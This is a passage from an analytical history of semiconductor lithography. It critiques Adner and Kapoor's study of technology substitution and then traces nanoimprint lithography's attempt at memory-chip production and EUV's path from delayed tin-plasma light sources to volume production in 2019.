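Adner and Kapoor concluded that the outcomes were fully consistent with their predictions and that both variables are needed to explain them. Their data support the mask and resist variable much better than the other variable. All five tools that needed little new work on masks and resists took over within seven years, while the five that needed a lot either took eleven years or never took over. If the coding were unrelated to the outcomes, the chance of a split this clean would be 1 in 252.

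The argument that an old tool's room to improve delays its replacement rests mainly on I-line. Of the five tools that needed little new work, I-line was the slowest to take over, but there was a one in five chance of that even if room to improve had no effect. The gap is also small. The 2011 draft lists five years for G-line and seven for I-line, but it also dates I-line's takeover to 1991, only six years after its launch.

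Electron-beam and X-ray tools go against the prediction. The leading technology, projection, could hardly improve, so Adner and Kapoor expected these tools to rise rapidly after a long delay, once masks and resists were ready, but they never did. Adner and Kapoor explain that G-line arrived first and quickly displaced projection, which showed how weak projection had been. That is a reasonable account of events, but the prediction is very hard to disprove if any other newcomer's success can count as the predicted rise. *In with the New?*, a summary from Adner's own Tuck School of Business, describes tools in this position as spreading at an intermediate rate, which does not fit these two either.

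An appendix to the draft adds four cases in which the new tool needed much work and the old one had little room to improve. In three, 248 nm or dry 193 nm tools overtook an older technology in five to eight years. In the fourth, 157 nm tools never overtook I-line. But all four cases compare the new tool with an older technology that other new tools were also displacing. A new tool will usually overtake a declining product before it overtakes the leader, so the shorter times are only weak support for the draft's argument.

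The researchers also measured improvement after the fact, so the new tool's success or failure can affect the result. If a new tool takes over quickly, firms stop spending on the old one, which then appears to have had little room to improve. This matters less for contact, proximity and projection tools, which had clear physical limits. The reverse can happen when the new tool is late. In its 1991 roadmap, the industry expected 248 nm tools to stop at 250 nm. When resist problems delayed 193 nm light, companies moved research money back to 248 nm, and those tools reached 130 nm in 2001. This shift, which Adner and Kapoor themselves call a "last resort", means that their two variables are not independent.

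The study's high-or-low coding hides differences of degree, and its choice of cases also affects the result. The study excludes electron projection and ion projection because neither reached the market, so it leaves out some of the most expensive failures. It also treats immersion as a new generation, although immersion reused most of the dry 193 nm technology. If immersion were counted as an improvement to the old tool, there would be three fast takeovers instead of four.

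The study assumes that every newcomer was superior because it had better resolution. In the researchers' analysis of 90 tools, resolution alone explained 88% of the variation in price, and halving the line width was associated with a price about 2.2 times as high. But the analysis covered only optical tools, so it is weak evidence of what buyers would pay for a slow machine that prints fine lines. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* argues that only optical lithography combined fine resolution with accurate overlay and high throughput. Adner and Kapoor acknowledge that an electron beam could take up to ten hours to write a wafer. Direct write does not use masks, so better masks would not have helped.

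Adner and Kapoor chose to study lithography partly because it lacks network effects, in which a product such as a telephone becomes more useful as more people own it. A lithography tool does not print better when a competitor buys the same model, so one common cause of lock-in is absent. However, they state this without testing it, and chipmakers can still benefit indirectly from each other's purchases, because a larger market gives mask and resist makers more reason to support the tool.

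### Extending the scheme to EUV and nanoimprint

Adner and Kapoor did not code EUV or nanoimprint, and their data end in 2009. In 2007 they wrote in Semiconductor Digest that EUV's progress would also depend on masks and resists. EUV needed much new work on both, since its masks are mirrors.

The old tool, immersion lithography, is harder to classify. It was already close to its limits in NA and k1 when ASML shipped its first preproduction EUV machine in 2010. By the study's measure it had little room to improve, which would put EUV in the same group as X-ray lithography. But multiple patterning let chipmakers go well beyond the limit of a single exposure. If that counts as improvement, EUV belongs with 248 nm and dry 193 nm light, among the slowest successful tools. This grouping fits better, since the first products with EUV-made chips took another nine years to arrive. Even so, the scheme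 leaves out EUV's weak light source, which is part of the tool rather than something the chipmaker adds.

EUV took over the most critical layers even though its single-exposure resolution of about 16 nm is only 2.4 times finer than immersion's 38 nm. In *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, Pease (2005) had argued that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it, and had called the continued pursuit of EUV irrational.

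Nanoimprint fits the slow group more easily. It needed a new liquid resist and nearly flawless templates with patterns the same size as those on the chip, and it competed with optical tools that chipmakers were still extending with multiple patterning. The scheme therefore predicts a very slow takeover or none, though it does not rule out a smaller market. A Semiconductor Digest commentary written while EUV was still in development predicted that nanoimprint would help with certain layers of certain chips.

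## Nanoimprint's first attempt at chip production, 1995–2018

Stephen Chou's first nanoimprint experiments, published in 1995, made finer features than an immersion tool can print in a single exposure today. Nanoimprint uses no lens, so the resolution formula does not apply to it. Its mould, called a template, can reproduce almost any detail that the template maker can cut. But the template must touch the resist in every field of every wafer, and most of the method's problems come from that contact.

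### Hot polymer and liquid resist

Chou's group heated a solid polymer film to soften it, pressed the template into it, let the film cool with the template in place, and then removed the template. According to *Imprint of sub-25 nm vias and trenches in polymers* (1995), the holes and trenches in the film matched the template completely. The group expected to make features smaller than 10 nm with a better template, and already proposed using the method to manufacture integrated circuits.

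At the University of Texas at Austin, the mechanical engineer S. V. Sreenivasan and Grant Willson, who had helped to invent the amplified resist at IBM, also began with hot pressing. *Development and advantages of step-and-flash lithography* (Colburn, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) explains why their group gave it up. Even after long pressing, the thick polymer did not move completely out from under the flat parts of a template. Heat and pressure would also have spoiled the alignment between layers. Silicon expands by about two parts in a million more per degree than the silica glass of a template, so if both warm by one degree, their patterns differ in width by about 50 nm across a 26 mm field.

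The group's alternative, step-and-flash imprint lithography, uses a thin liquid resist. The template is transparent, so a flash of ultraviolet light can harden the resist through it, and the machine can detect the layer below. The process runs at room temperature and a pressure of 2 to 3 pounds per square inch, compared with more than 40 for the group's hot version. By 2001 the group had rebuilt an optical machine donated by IBM and used it to make lines 60 nm wide. The developers later renamed the method jet-and-flash, after the inkjet nozzles that dispense the resist.

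*Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits* (Sreenivasan, 2017) cites laboratory work from 2004 with lines only 5 nm wide. The article is the fullest public account of the method, but Sreenivasan worked for the Canon subsidiary that was developing it.

### One imprint, step by step

Sreenivasan described the process roughly as follows:

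1. Inkjet nozzles place 10,000 to 100,000 droplets of resist on one field of 26 by 33 mm. Each droplet holds about a trillionth of a litre. The nozzles put more resist where the template has more hollows to fill.
2. Air pressure bows the template by 10 to 15 µm, so that its centre touches the droplets first. As the template flattens, the droplets merge from the centre outwards and drive the air ahead of them.
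3. Capillary force draws the liquid into the hollows. Meanwhile the machine lines the template up with the layer below. Filling and alignment together take about 1.1 seconds.
4. Ultraviolet light hardens the resist in about a tenth of a second.
5. The machine lifts the template off in another tenth of a second. A coating on the template helps it come free, and an adhesive layer on the wafer holds the resist down.
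6. After the whole wafer has been through the machine, an etching tool removes the thin film of resist that remains between the features.

This last film, the residual layer, must be thin and even because the etch that clears it also wears down the features. For features 50 nm tall, Sreenivasan put the layer's thickness at 13 to 25 nm, varying by about 3 nm. A spin-coated film of uniform thickness would not work because dense parts of the pattern need more resist than empty parts.

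### Why filling takes so long

Gas trapped between the droplets or in the template's hollows leaves a void if the resist hardens too soon. Very small bubbles take time to dissolve in the liquid. An operator can therefore run the machine faster by accepting more defects, and Sreenivasan warned that a throughput figure means little without the matching defect figure.

About 100 fields cover a 300 mm wafer, including the incomplete ones at its edge. At 1.5 seconds each they take 150 seconds. Sreenivasan's output of 20 wafers an hour allows 180 seconds per wafer, which leaves about 30 seconds for loading and other tasks:

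wafers per hour = 3,600 / (100 × seconds per field + 30)

If everything except filling and alignment takes 0.4 seconds per field, the formula gives:

| Filling and alignment | Time per field | One station | Four stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 13 wafers an hour | 53 wafers an hour |
| 1.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 20 wafers an hour | 80 wafers an hour |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 30 wafers an hour | 120 wafers an hour |
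| None | 0.4 seconds | 51 wafers an hour | 206 wafers an hour |

Canon put four stations into one machine to reach 80 wafers an hour. Even with instant filling, such a machine would have been slower than the immersion tools of 2016, which exposed about 275 an hour. Kazunori Iwamoto of Canon said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Ready For Nanoimprint?* that reaching 200 wafers an hour would require larger fields. In the meantime, Canon shortened the filling time with smaller, more closely spaced droplets and a resist that spread faster. It also asked chip designers to add dummy features in large empty areas so that the resist would spread more evenly.

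Nanoimprint did not have to match immersion's speed, however, because its machines needed no costly lens or laser. Sreenivasan's target was more than 5 wafers an hour for every $1 million of equipment. A machine that processed 80 wafers an hour would meet that target if it cost less than $16 million. A 2016 immersion tool, at $50 million to $60 million, also processed about 5 wafers an hour for every $1 million.

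### How one flaw repeats

Like an X-ray mask, a template carries the pattern at its final size, but Sreenivasan argued that this had become less of a handicap. Optical masks now contained so many tiny corrections that their smallest features were less than 1.3 times the size of those on a template, and the mask pattern covered 16 times the area. The Japanese mask maker Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) could write templates with lines well below 20 nm and place the pattern to within 1.5 nm. DNP later bought a multi-beam mask writer from IMS and reached 14 nm.

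Keeping the template intact was harder. The residual layer of resist between the template and the wafer is less than 25 nm thick, so a larger hard particle can get caught there and damage both surfaces. No pellicle can shield the template from dust, because the template must touch the resist.

The inventors had played down this danger in 2001. Colburn and colleagues followed one badly contaminated patch of a template under a microscope and found it clean after eight imprints, because the resist had carried the dirt away. "The best way to clean a template is to use it," they wrote. This was good evidence that imprinting can remove loose dirt, but it did not address permanent damage.

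Suppose a field holds eight memory chips of about 1 cm² each, and a particle makes one fatal flaw in the template. One chip in eight then fails on every wafer, or 75 out of 600. If the factory notices after 300 wafers, it has lost 22,500 chips. A particle that spoiled a single imprint without damaging the template would have ruined only one chip. If each of the eight chips in the template has one fatal flaw, the yield falls to zero, although the template has less than one flaw per square centimetre. If a single large processor fills the whole field, one fatal flaw reduces the yield to zero.

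Memory chips can survive some of these flaws because they have spare cells and error correction. Sreenivasan's cost model allowed about five repeating flaws per square centimetre on a worn template. Logic chips have much less redundancy, and he put their limit at 0.01 defects per square centimetre from all causes. A single repeating flaw per field amounts to 0.12 per square centimetre, so a template for logic would have to be free of flaws when new and remain so in use. This is one reason the developers chose flash memory as their first market.

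Copying templates lowered the cost of replacing worn ones. An electron-beam machine needs hours to write a master template, but a special imprint tool can then copy it cheaply. If one master yields 100 copies and each copy prints 1,000 wafers, the master serves 100,000 wafers. By 2017 Canon's machine was adding about 0.0008 particles per wafer, or one every 1,250 wafers. If particles arrive at random at that rate, a template has only a 45% chance of printing 1,000 wafers without encountering one. Sreenivasan expected templates to reach a 1,000-wafer lifetime by the end of 2017, but he called it the key remaining challenge.

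Lifting the template off causes other defects. Sideways force can distort or topple features, and weak resist can tear and stay behind in the template. Developers reduced this damage by using tougher resist and keeping features no more than about 2.5 times as tall as they were wide.

### Aligning two plates that touch

While the resist fills the template's pattern, microscopes look through the template at marks near its four corners. A moving stage corrects errors in position and rotation, while 16 actuators squeeze the template's edges to adjust its size and shape. This must all happen in about a second, before the light hardens the resist.

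Marks at the corners cannot reveal more complicated distortions inside the field. Canon corrected some of these by heating small areas of the wafer with a laser and an array of tiny mirrors, which in one test cut the distortion within a field from 2.5 nm to 0.67 nm. But the machine could correct only distortions that engineers had already measured and that recurred from field to field or wafer to wafer.

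The resist could also spoil overlay. Tatsuhiko Higashiki of Toshiba explained in SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography and nanodefect management for semiconductor fabrication* that liquid close to a surface stops flowing freely. This changes its viscosity and can bend the template, which affects overlay near the wafer's edge.

### From a start-up to a memory factory

The University of Texas group's method became the basis of Molecular Imprints, a company founded in Austin in 2001. The 2003 industry roadmap (republished by the Semiconductor Industry Association, 2018) listed nanoimprint alongside EUV and electron projection as a candidate for 32 nm chips and beyond. *Nanoimprint lithography continues to advance* (2004) predicted that those chips would arrive in about 2009, and suggested that nanoimprint might even challenge EUV if its defect density became low enough.

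Toshiba became the main customer almost by accident. Higashiki told Semiconductor Engineering that around 2006 he wanted a fairly cheap tool for making small test structures, and did not imagine that imprint could be used for mass production. The first results were encouraging. In 2007, Molecular Imprints' *Toshiba Validates Imprint Lithography for 22-nm Node CMOS Device Fabrication* announced dense 24 nm features and as few as 0.3 defects per square centimetre. Canon reported 5 defects per square centimetre nine years later, but the two figures are not comparable because the 2007 announcement gave neither the throughput nor the smallest defect that the inspection could find.

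From 2008 to 2012 Toshiba also tested what share of imprinted wires worked. Each wire was 10 metres long, folded back and forth, with a half-pitch of 26 nm. By 2012 more than 90% of them worked, which Sreenivasan presented as a milestone in validating the method for memory. The test was less demanding than the wires' length suggests, because each covered only about half a square millimetre. If faults are random, a 90% yield is compatible with some 20 fatal faults per square centimetre.

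Canon began its own nanoimprint research in 2004 and started working with Molecular Imprints in 2009. In February 2014 it agreed to buy the company's semiconductor business, and Molecular Imprints (2014) said that flash memory production would follow within two years. In 2015 Toshiba reported a working memory device with one critical layer made by imprint, and signed an agreement with the Korean memory maker SK Hynix to develop the technology for practical use in 2017. Canon (2017) announced in July 2017 that it had supplied its production machine to Toshiba's memory plant at Yokkaichi.

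By then Toshiba no longer needed the machine for its original purpose. It had planned to use nanoimprint for planar flash memory, in which makers fit more data on a chip by shrinking the cells. But the cells were becoming too small to work well, and the industry moved to 3D flash, which stacks them in layers. 3D flash has larger features, and its hardest steps are depositing the films and etching deep holes through them, so nanoimprint's fine resolution had become less useful to Toshiba, the technology's most committed customer. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Happened To Nanoimprint Litho?*, Toshiba therefore kept immersion for planar flash and planned to use nanoimprint for certain layers of 3D flash, mainly to save money.

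The machine's performance had meanwhile improved quickly:

| | Overlay with an optical layer | Defects per cm² | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | – | 40 |
| 2016 | 4.8 nm | 5 (Canon), 1 (Toshiba) | 60 |
| 2017 | 4 nm | 1.1 | 80 |
| 2018 | 3.4 nm | – | 90 |
| Flash memory needed | 5 nm | 1–10 | 5 per $1 million of equipment |
| DRAM needed | 3.5 nm | 1–10 | 5 per $1 million of equipment |
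| Logic needed | – | 0.01 | – |

By these requirements, which are Sreenivasan's, the machine was good enough for flash by 2017, except for the life of its templates. Others set stricter requirements. In 2016 Higashiki wanted defects to fall from 5 per square centimetre to 1, and expected an overlay of 2 to 3 nm. Canon's own target for production was 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but in 2017 its machine still produced ten times that many.

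Higashiki hoped to start production in 2018, but Canon's *Nanoimprint opens a new door to the future of digital society*, from the same year, describes the machine at Yokkaichi as still undergoing verification. Toshiba's memory business, since renamed Kioxia, was still evaluating nanoimprint in 2025.

### Whether more money would have helped

Molecular Imprints was a small company with far less money than the developers of EUV. In *Congressional Testimony for the March 11, 2008 Hearing of the House Committee*, its chief executive, Melliar-Smith (2008), reported 90 employees, about $15 million in government support and more than $60 million from investors and industry. By 2014 it had raised $165 million. Semiconductor Engineering's *Billions And Billions Invested* gave estimates of $14 billion to $21 billion for all EUV research, roughly a hundred times as much. That comparison exaggerates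 the gap, because the EUV total includes spending by laboratories, universities and suppliers, while the nanoimprint figure leaves out what Canon, Toshiba and DNP spent themselves. ASML alone had put about $2.8 billion into EUV, 17 times what Molecular Imprints had raised, and had some 1,000 engineers working on the light source.

Supplier support was less lopsided than funding. Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes ASML's lenses, led an investment round in 2003, as Semiconductor Digest reported, and became the distributor in Europe. DNP also invested, and in 2011 it received the first machine for copying templates. By 2016 Higashiki counted 50 companies in the supply chain, including several leading resist makers. But the developers still depended on DNP as their exclusive template partner, and they had to develop the resist themselves. Inkjet printing uses about 1% as much resist as spin coating,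 and suppliers charge by volume, so they had little to gain from a new product.

Dan Rubin, an investor on the board of Molecular Imprints, complained in 2014 that EUV had received "a crazy amount of funding" on weak evidence that it would work. Melliar-Smith thought in 2016 that nanoimprint could even be used for logic if defects fell by another factor of 100. Chou said that replacing an existing technology takes a long time. All three had a stake in nanoimprint. G. Dan Hutcheson of VLSI Research was confident that EUV would succeed but did not expect nanoimprint to follow it, because nanoimprint had done well in other markets but not in semiconductors.

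The figures after 2014 give the developers some support. Under Canon's ownership, throughput more than doubled in four years and overlay error fell by almost a third in two. Because a larger company's engineers made such quick progress, the earlier work was probably underfunded. With the same effort five years earlier, nanoimprint might have been ready while planar flash was still shrinking and Toshiba still needed finer lines. This is the most plausible way more money could have changed the outcome, though it would have won nanoimprint a place in flash memory without displacing photolithography.

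Template wear is the best argument on the other side. Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, reported that templates lasted about 50 wafers, while Canon claimed more than ten times that number. They attributed the lower figure to unnamed customers who were trying out the machine. At 20 wafers an hour, such a template would wear out in two and a half hours, about as long as it takes to inspect one. Koch and Patel considered overlay difficult but solvable, but they saw no clear solution for the template, because pressing such fine features into resist about once a second tends to break them off, and the broken pieces become particles that can do further damage. If the 50-wafer figure is right, Canon, a large and experienced toolmaker, had not solved in eleven years the problem that Sreenivasan expected to solve in 2017.

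## How extreme ultraviolet became a production tool, 2001–2019

In 2014, when the nanoimprint investor Dan Rubin complained about the money going to EUV, the technology was ten years behind its original schedule, and its light sources gave less than half the power that chipmakers wanted. Five years later, Samsung and TSMC were selling chips made with EUV. The light source, the part of the machine that differs most from older tools, caused much of the delay.

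### Light from molten tin

An EUV source heats tin until it becomes a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost many of their electrons. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, described the design used by Cymer, the Californian company that makes ASML's sources. Gas pressure pushes molten tin through a nozzle, and vibrations break the jet into droplets about 30 µm wide. Fifty thousand droplets cross a vacuum chamber every second. A carbon dioxide laser on the floor below hits each one twice. The first, weaker pulse spreads out the droplet, which would otherwise be much smaller than the laser beam and miss most of its energy. The second pulse turns the tin into plasma, which gives off EUV light in all directions. A curved mirror called the collector gathers part of this light and focuses it through a small opening into the rest of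 the machine.

The American laboratories had used xenon, which left little debris. According to *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012), xenon turned at most 1% of the laser's energy into usable light, while tin turned 4 to 5% when hit by a carbon dioxide laser. Cymer chose tin in 2006. Tin debris coats and erodes the collector mirror, so Cymer filled the chamber with low-pressure hydrogen. The gas slows the fast tin ions, and hydrogen atoms combine with tin on the mirror to form another gas, stannane, which pumps remove.

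### Where the light goes

*EUV Source for High Volume Manufacturing* (Fomenkov, 2017) gave the power at each stage of a 250-watt (W) source. The laser delivers 21,500 W to the tin, and the plasma turns 6% of that, or 1,290 W, into usable light. The collector reflects 41% of this light, and the source keeps 10% in reserve to even out differences between pulses, which leaves 476 W. Some light misses the collector and hydrogen absorbs some, so about 250 W passes through the opening.

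Beyond the opening, the light meets about eleven reflecting surfaces: four mirrors that shape the beam, the mask, and six mirrors that shrink the pattern onto the wafer. All eleven have the same kind of layered coating as the mirrors in the American prototype, and the mask also has a patterned absorbing layer on top. Each surface reflects at most about 70% of the light:

0.7¹¹ = 0.02

At best, then, 2% of the light gets through. Fomenkov and colleagues estimated that in practice a source had to supply 200 W to put 0.55 W, or about 0.3%, on the wafer. Mirrors reach their best reflectivity only over a narrow range of wavelengths and angles, and there are other losses.

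How many wafers an hour this light can expose depends on the resist. In a 2017 test, an ASML machine with a 207 W source exposed 126 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). That is 28.6 seconds per wafer. If the machine exposes for 60% of the time, a share that Fomenkov and colleagues call typical, it spends about 17 seconds exposing each wafer and 11.4 seconds on moving and swapping. Exposure time rises with the dose and falls with the power:

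seconds per wafer = 177 × dose / power + 11.4

| Source power | Wafers an hour at 10 mJ/cm² | At 20 mJ/cm² | At 40 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 W | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 W | 77 | 44 | 24 |
| 100 W | 124 | 77 | 44 |
| 250 W | 195 | 141 | 91 |

The first sources in customers' factories produced 10 W in 2011, when immersion tools were exposing about 175 wafers an hour. Developers worried about resist as much as power because, as the table shows, doubling the dose cancels the benefit of doubling the power.

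### A date that kept moving

EUV LLC, the consortium led by Intel, had aimed to have a factory-ready machine "on the floor in 2004". The consortium closed that year after delivering a prototype, with a production machine still years away. In 2003, Microprocessor Report wrote that Intel planned to use EUV in 2009, and perhaps for some chips in 2007 or 2008. According to SemiWiki, the industry's expected date then slipped by four years between 2003 and 2006, from 2009 to 2013, with a forecast of 2011 made in 2005.

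Pease called work on EUV irrational in 2005. By then, VerWey recounts, several other researchers had declared it "headed for failure". The industry's list of problems included weak and short-lived light sources, mask defects, unprotected masks, mirrors that wore out, and resists that were too slow or too rough.

ASML shipped two demonstration machines in 2006, to IMEC in Belgium and a research centre in New York state. The first took 23 hours to expose one wafer. Nikon also built EUV machines and said in 2007 that the first two would go to Intel and a Japanese joint venture. Canon struggled and by 2009 had decided to give up EUV. That year it began working with Molecular Imprints on nanoimprint. Also in 2009, Intel researcher Sam Sivakumar told an EUV conference that Intel would have its next-but-one generation of chips ready in 2013, but IEEE Spectrum reported that he would not say whether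 Intel would use EUV to print them.

VerWey writes that Nikon stopped developing EUV machines in 2011 because of the rising cost. By then, two of the three companies that knew most about lithography tools had decided EUV was not worth further investment, leaving only ASML.

### Source power, promised and achieved

The power target rose over time. NIST's *Next Generation Lithography* (2011), a white paper by staff of Cymer, SEMATECH and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, said that toolmakers had asked for 115 W to expose 100 wafers an hour, assuming a resist that needed 5 mJ/cm². A resist that needed 10 mJ/cm² would require 180 W. A year later, Farrar and colleagues assumed 15 mJ/cm² and put the requirement at about 250 W.

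| Year | Planned power | Usable power achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | – | 10 W at customers |
| 2012 | – | 20 W at customers |
| 2013 | 250 W | 50–55 W in development |
| 2014 | 250 W between 2014 and 2016 | Over 40 W by mid-year |
| Early 2016 | 250 W by the end of the year | 210 W for an hour in development |
| 2017 | – | 250 W in development, first shipments late in the year |
| 2018 | – | 250 W at customers |

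Announced power levels were often much higher than the power customers could use. Silicon Semiconductor's *Cymer first to reach 100W EUV milestone* reported 100 W in short bursts, and in 2012 Farrar and colleagues described bursts of up to 160 W, but the source ran only about 3% of the time in that test. A factory needs a steady dose for hours, and Cymer's installed sources produced 20 W under those conditions.

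The missed dates damaged confidence. IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening* noted that ASML had once expected to have a 250 W light source in 2013. That year, Stefan Wurm of SEMATECH admitted that the source was proving far harder to develop than expected, according to Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017).

Hosler (2024), in *Brighter, Sustainable Light Sources for Moore's Law*, recalls that ASML, GlobalFoundries and several laboratories studied free-electron lasers, which use a particle accelerator to make light, as an alternative EUV source. One accelerator would have had to serve many lithography machines, as IBM's synchrotron was meant to do for X-rays, so a breakdown could have stopped them all. Chipmakers judged this too risky, especially while EUV had other unsolved problems.

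Three improvements account for the rise from 10 to 250 W. The laser power reaching the tin rose from about 8 to 21.5 kilowatts, a factor of 2.7. The share of that energy converted into usable light rose from 0.8% to 6%, a factor of 7.5. Better control let the source use 90% of its output instead of 55%, a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply to about 33, somewhat more than the 25-fold gain. The conversion of laser energy improved the most, mainly because of the first pulse, which spreads the tin droplet. Cymer had shown early results with this method in 2011, but finding the best shape and density for the tin took years of experiments and plasma modelling.

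### A mirror next to exploding tin

More power also meant more debris. In 2011 a collector could lose 10% of its reflectivity after two billion pulses, which at 50,000 a second is about 11 hours. Protective coatings and better use of hydrogen slowed the damage, and engineers also learned to replace the mirror faster. Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, compared three generations of machine:

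| Machine introduced | Source power | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Time to replace collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 80 W | 0.6% | 120 hours |
| 2015 | 125 W | 0.4% | 50 hours |
| 2017 | 250 W | 0.15% | 28 hours |

If a factory replaced the collector once it had lost half its reflectivity, then at the rates in the table the 2013 machine would need a 120-hour stop after about 460 hours of firing, and the 2017 machine a 28-hour stop after about 1,850 hours. ASML designed its 2019 machine to cut the stop to less than eight hours. Developers had originally wanted the most critical parts to last 30,000 hours. The collector fell far short of that, but faster replacement made its short life tolerable.

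### Masks without flaws or covers

In 2000, the American laboratories needed to reduce mask defects by another factor of a hundred. EUV masks are unusually sensitive to defects because a flaw can lie hidden beneath the reflecting layers. A bump 3.4 nm high, about a dozen atoms, shortens the light's round trip by 6.8 nm, or half a wavelength, which is enough to make light from the bump cancel light from around it.

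The 2011 white paper says that the industry had ranked defect-free masks among its three worst technical problems since 2003. Polishing, cleaning and coating the masks all added defects. Existing inspection tools generally missed defects smaller than 32 nm, although 16 nm defects mattered for the chips that EUV was meant to print. Nobody made equipment that could find them, and the white paper described it as too expensive for any one company to develop. The white paper was a request for public money, so there was reason to stress the difficulty, but the shortage was real. KLA and Lasertec have since supplied the equipment.

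A clean mask can also pick up particles inside the lithography machine. ASML's target was fewer than one added particle per 10,000 wafers, and by early 2019 its machines were close but did not meet it consistently. Canon's nanoimprint machine was adding about eight per 10,000 wafers in 2017. Each of those particles could damage the template, whereas nothing touches the patterned face of an EUV mask.

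A pellicle would keep particles out of focus, as it does in DUV machines. But almost every material absorbs EUV light, so an EUV pellicle has to be extremely thin and still withstand the heat. By 2017, ASML had confirmed its pellicle only up to 140 W, or about 205 W with extra cooling. By 2019 the pellicle lasted for at least 10,000 wafers at 250 W, but it let through only 83% of the light. The light crosses it twice, going to and from the mask, so only 0.83², or 69%, gets through. By the formula above, a machine that exposes 141 wafers an hour without a pellicle would expose about 113 with one. Chipmakers therefore had to either accept lower output or run without a pellicle and risk particles on the mask.

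### Too few photons

An EUV photon has about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains about one-fourteenth as many photons. At 20 mJ/cm², about 14 EUV photons land on each square nanometre. They arrive at random, so some spots get fewer than others.

This matters because a chip can have billions of contact holes, and SPIE's *EUV Delivers and Faces New Challenges* warns that one unopened hole can ruin the whole chip. If the resist absorbs a fifth of the light, a hole 20 nm wide absorbs about 850 photons on average at 20 mJ/cm², with a typical variation of 3.4%. Among a trillion such holes, the one that absorbed the fewest photons would fall about 24% below the average. At 5 mJ/cm², the dose in the original plans, the shortfall would be nearly half. A very fast resist would have made a weak source sufficient, but it would also have caused more random faults.

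Tests of resists for 16 nm lines in Fomenkov's 2019 talk show the same conflict. The dose fell from 50 mJ/cm² in 2013 to 21 in 2017, but line roughness rose from 4.4 to 5.5 nm. By 2019, better resists had reduced the roughness to 3.5 nm, but they needed 37 mJ/cm². At that dose, the formula gives 96 wafers an hour with a 250 W source, so EUV reached its power target but fell short of the throughput that the target was supposed to guarantee.

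### Who paid

Public money supported the early work. VerWey reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its advanced lithography programme in 2005 after spending an estimated $1 billion over 14 years. The programme covered more than EUV, and he does not say how much EUV received. Intel continued to pay during the industry's slump after 2001, and put $20 million into Cymer to keep it going. ASML was the largest known contributor, at an estimated $2.8 billion.

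In 2012, ASML's three largest customers agreed to invest in the company. VerWey describes ASML as short of cash, and writes that Intel committed $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each to fund EUV in exchange for shares. ASML's own documents show that most of this money did not pay for research:

| Customer | Research funding | Purchase of shares | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | €829 million | €2,513 million | 15% |
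| TSMC | €276 million | €838 million | 5% |
| Samsung | €276 million | €503 million | 3% |
| Total | €1.38 billion | €3.85 billion | 23% |

When the programme was complete, ASML (2012) confirmed that it would return all the money from the shares to its other shareholders. They received €9.18 a share that December, according to ASML. That left about a quarter of the €5.2 billion for research, spread over five years.

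Only part of the research money was for EUV. In its first announcement, ASML (2012) assigned €553 million of Intel's contribution to machines for 450 mm wafers, a size that factories still do not use, and €277 million to EUV. If TSMC's and Samsung's contributions all went to EUV, it received about €830 million, or €166 million a year. ASML also said that the programme was for EUV technology "beyond this current generation", so the money was not mainly meant to fix the problems with the existing machines. Intel's promise to order EUV machines in advance may have mattered as much as the research money, because it gave ASML and its suppliers a buyer.

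In October 2012, ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, more than the roughly $1.7 billion that the customers had promised for research. Part of the price was for Cymer's established business in DUV light sources, but the purchase, completed in 2013, gave ASML direct control over the EUV light source, the machine's largest problem. Other suppliers also invested. Trumpf, the German company that makes the carbon dioxide lasers, announced an $80 million factory for them in 2015.

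### Into production

Uptime improved more slowly than power. Cymer's sources were available about 70% of the time in 2012, and customers' machines did little better in early 2016, when makers of DUV tools aimed for 95%. By 2019 the sources at customers' factories were available more than 85% of the time, according to Fomenkov. One reason was that droplet generators ran longer, averaging more than 700 hours (about four weeks), up from about one week in 2012.

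Chris Mack, a lithography expert who had long doubted EUV, still warned in 2016 that it might arrive too late to be used, because transistors were approaching physical limits, leaving few generations of chips for it to print. But he also saw that the slowdown in chip development might give EUV time to catch up. ASML predicted that year that volume production would start in about 2018, and this time the forecast was nearly right.

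Volume production with EUV began in 2018 and 2019. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products in 2019, when TSMC introduced EUV in an improved version of its 7 nm process. By the middle of that year, customers had 38 of the machines ASML introduced in 2017, and EUV tools had exposed 4.5 million wafers, more than half of them since January 2018. Hosler writes that until 2019 the industry asked every year whether EUV was ready for production, or ever would be.

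### Commitment or room to improve

For more than a decade, EUV failed the same tests that engineers and chipmakers had used to reject its rivals, and its customers kept paying for it:

| Test | Rival it counted against | EUV's record |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Electron projection | One wafer in 23 hours in 2006; at 2011's source power, about 10 an hour by the formula above |
| Readiness on time | 157 nm light | First products ten years after Intel's planned date of 2009 |
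| Durable mask cover | 157 nm light | In 2019, a film that cost 31% of the light |
| Flawless masks | X-ray lithography | Inspection equipment still missing in 2011 |

One explanation is that EUV survived because the industry was committed to it. Chipmakers wanted a successor to immersion badly enough to accept excuses they would not have accepted for other methods, and each year of spending made it harder to stop. Mack told IEEE Spectrum that people at EUV workshops tended "to gloss over problems" because they feared that doubts would drive away money. Nikon and Canon left EUV when they could no longer justify the cost, and ASML might have done the same without customers who promised to buy its machines.

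The other explanation is that EUV had more room to improve. When Cymer's tin droplets were converting 0.8% of the laser's energy into usable light, tests on flat tin had already shown 4 to 5%, so engineers could reasonably expect large gains. They could also make the laser stronger and the mirror last longer without spoiling the image, whereas raising the beam current in SCALPEL blurred the pattern. Cymer's Japanese competitor Gigaphoton also reached 140 W, with a tin source that fired only half the time, which suggests that success did not depend on one company's money or luck.

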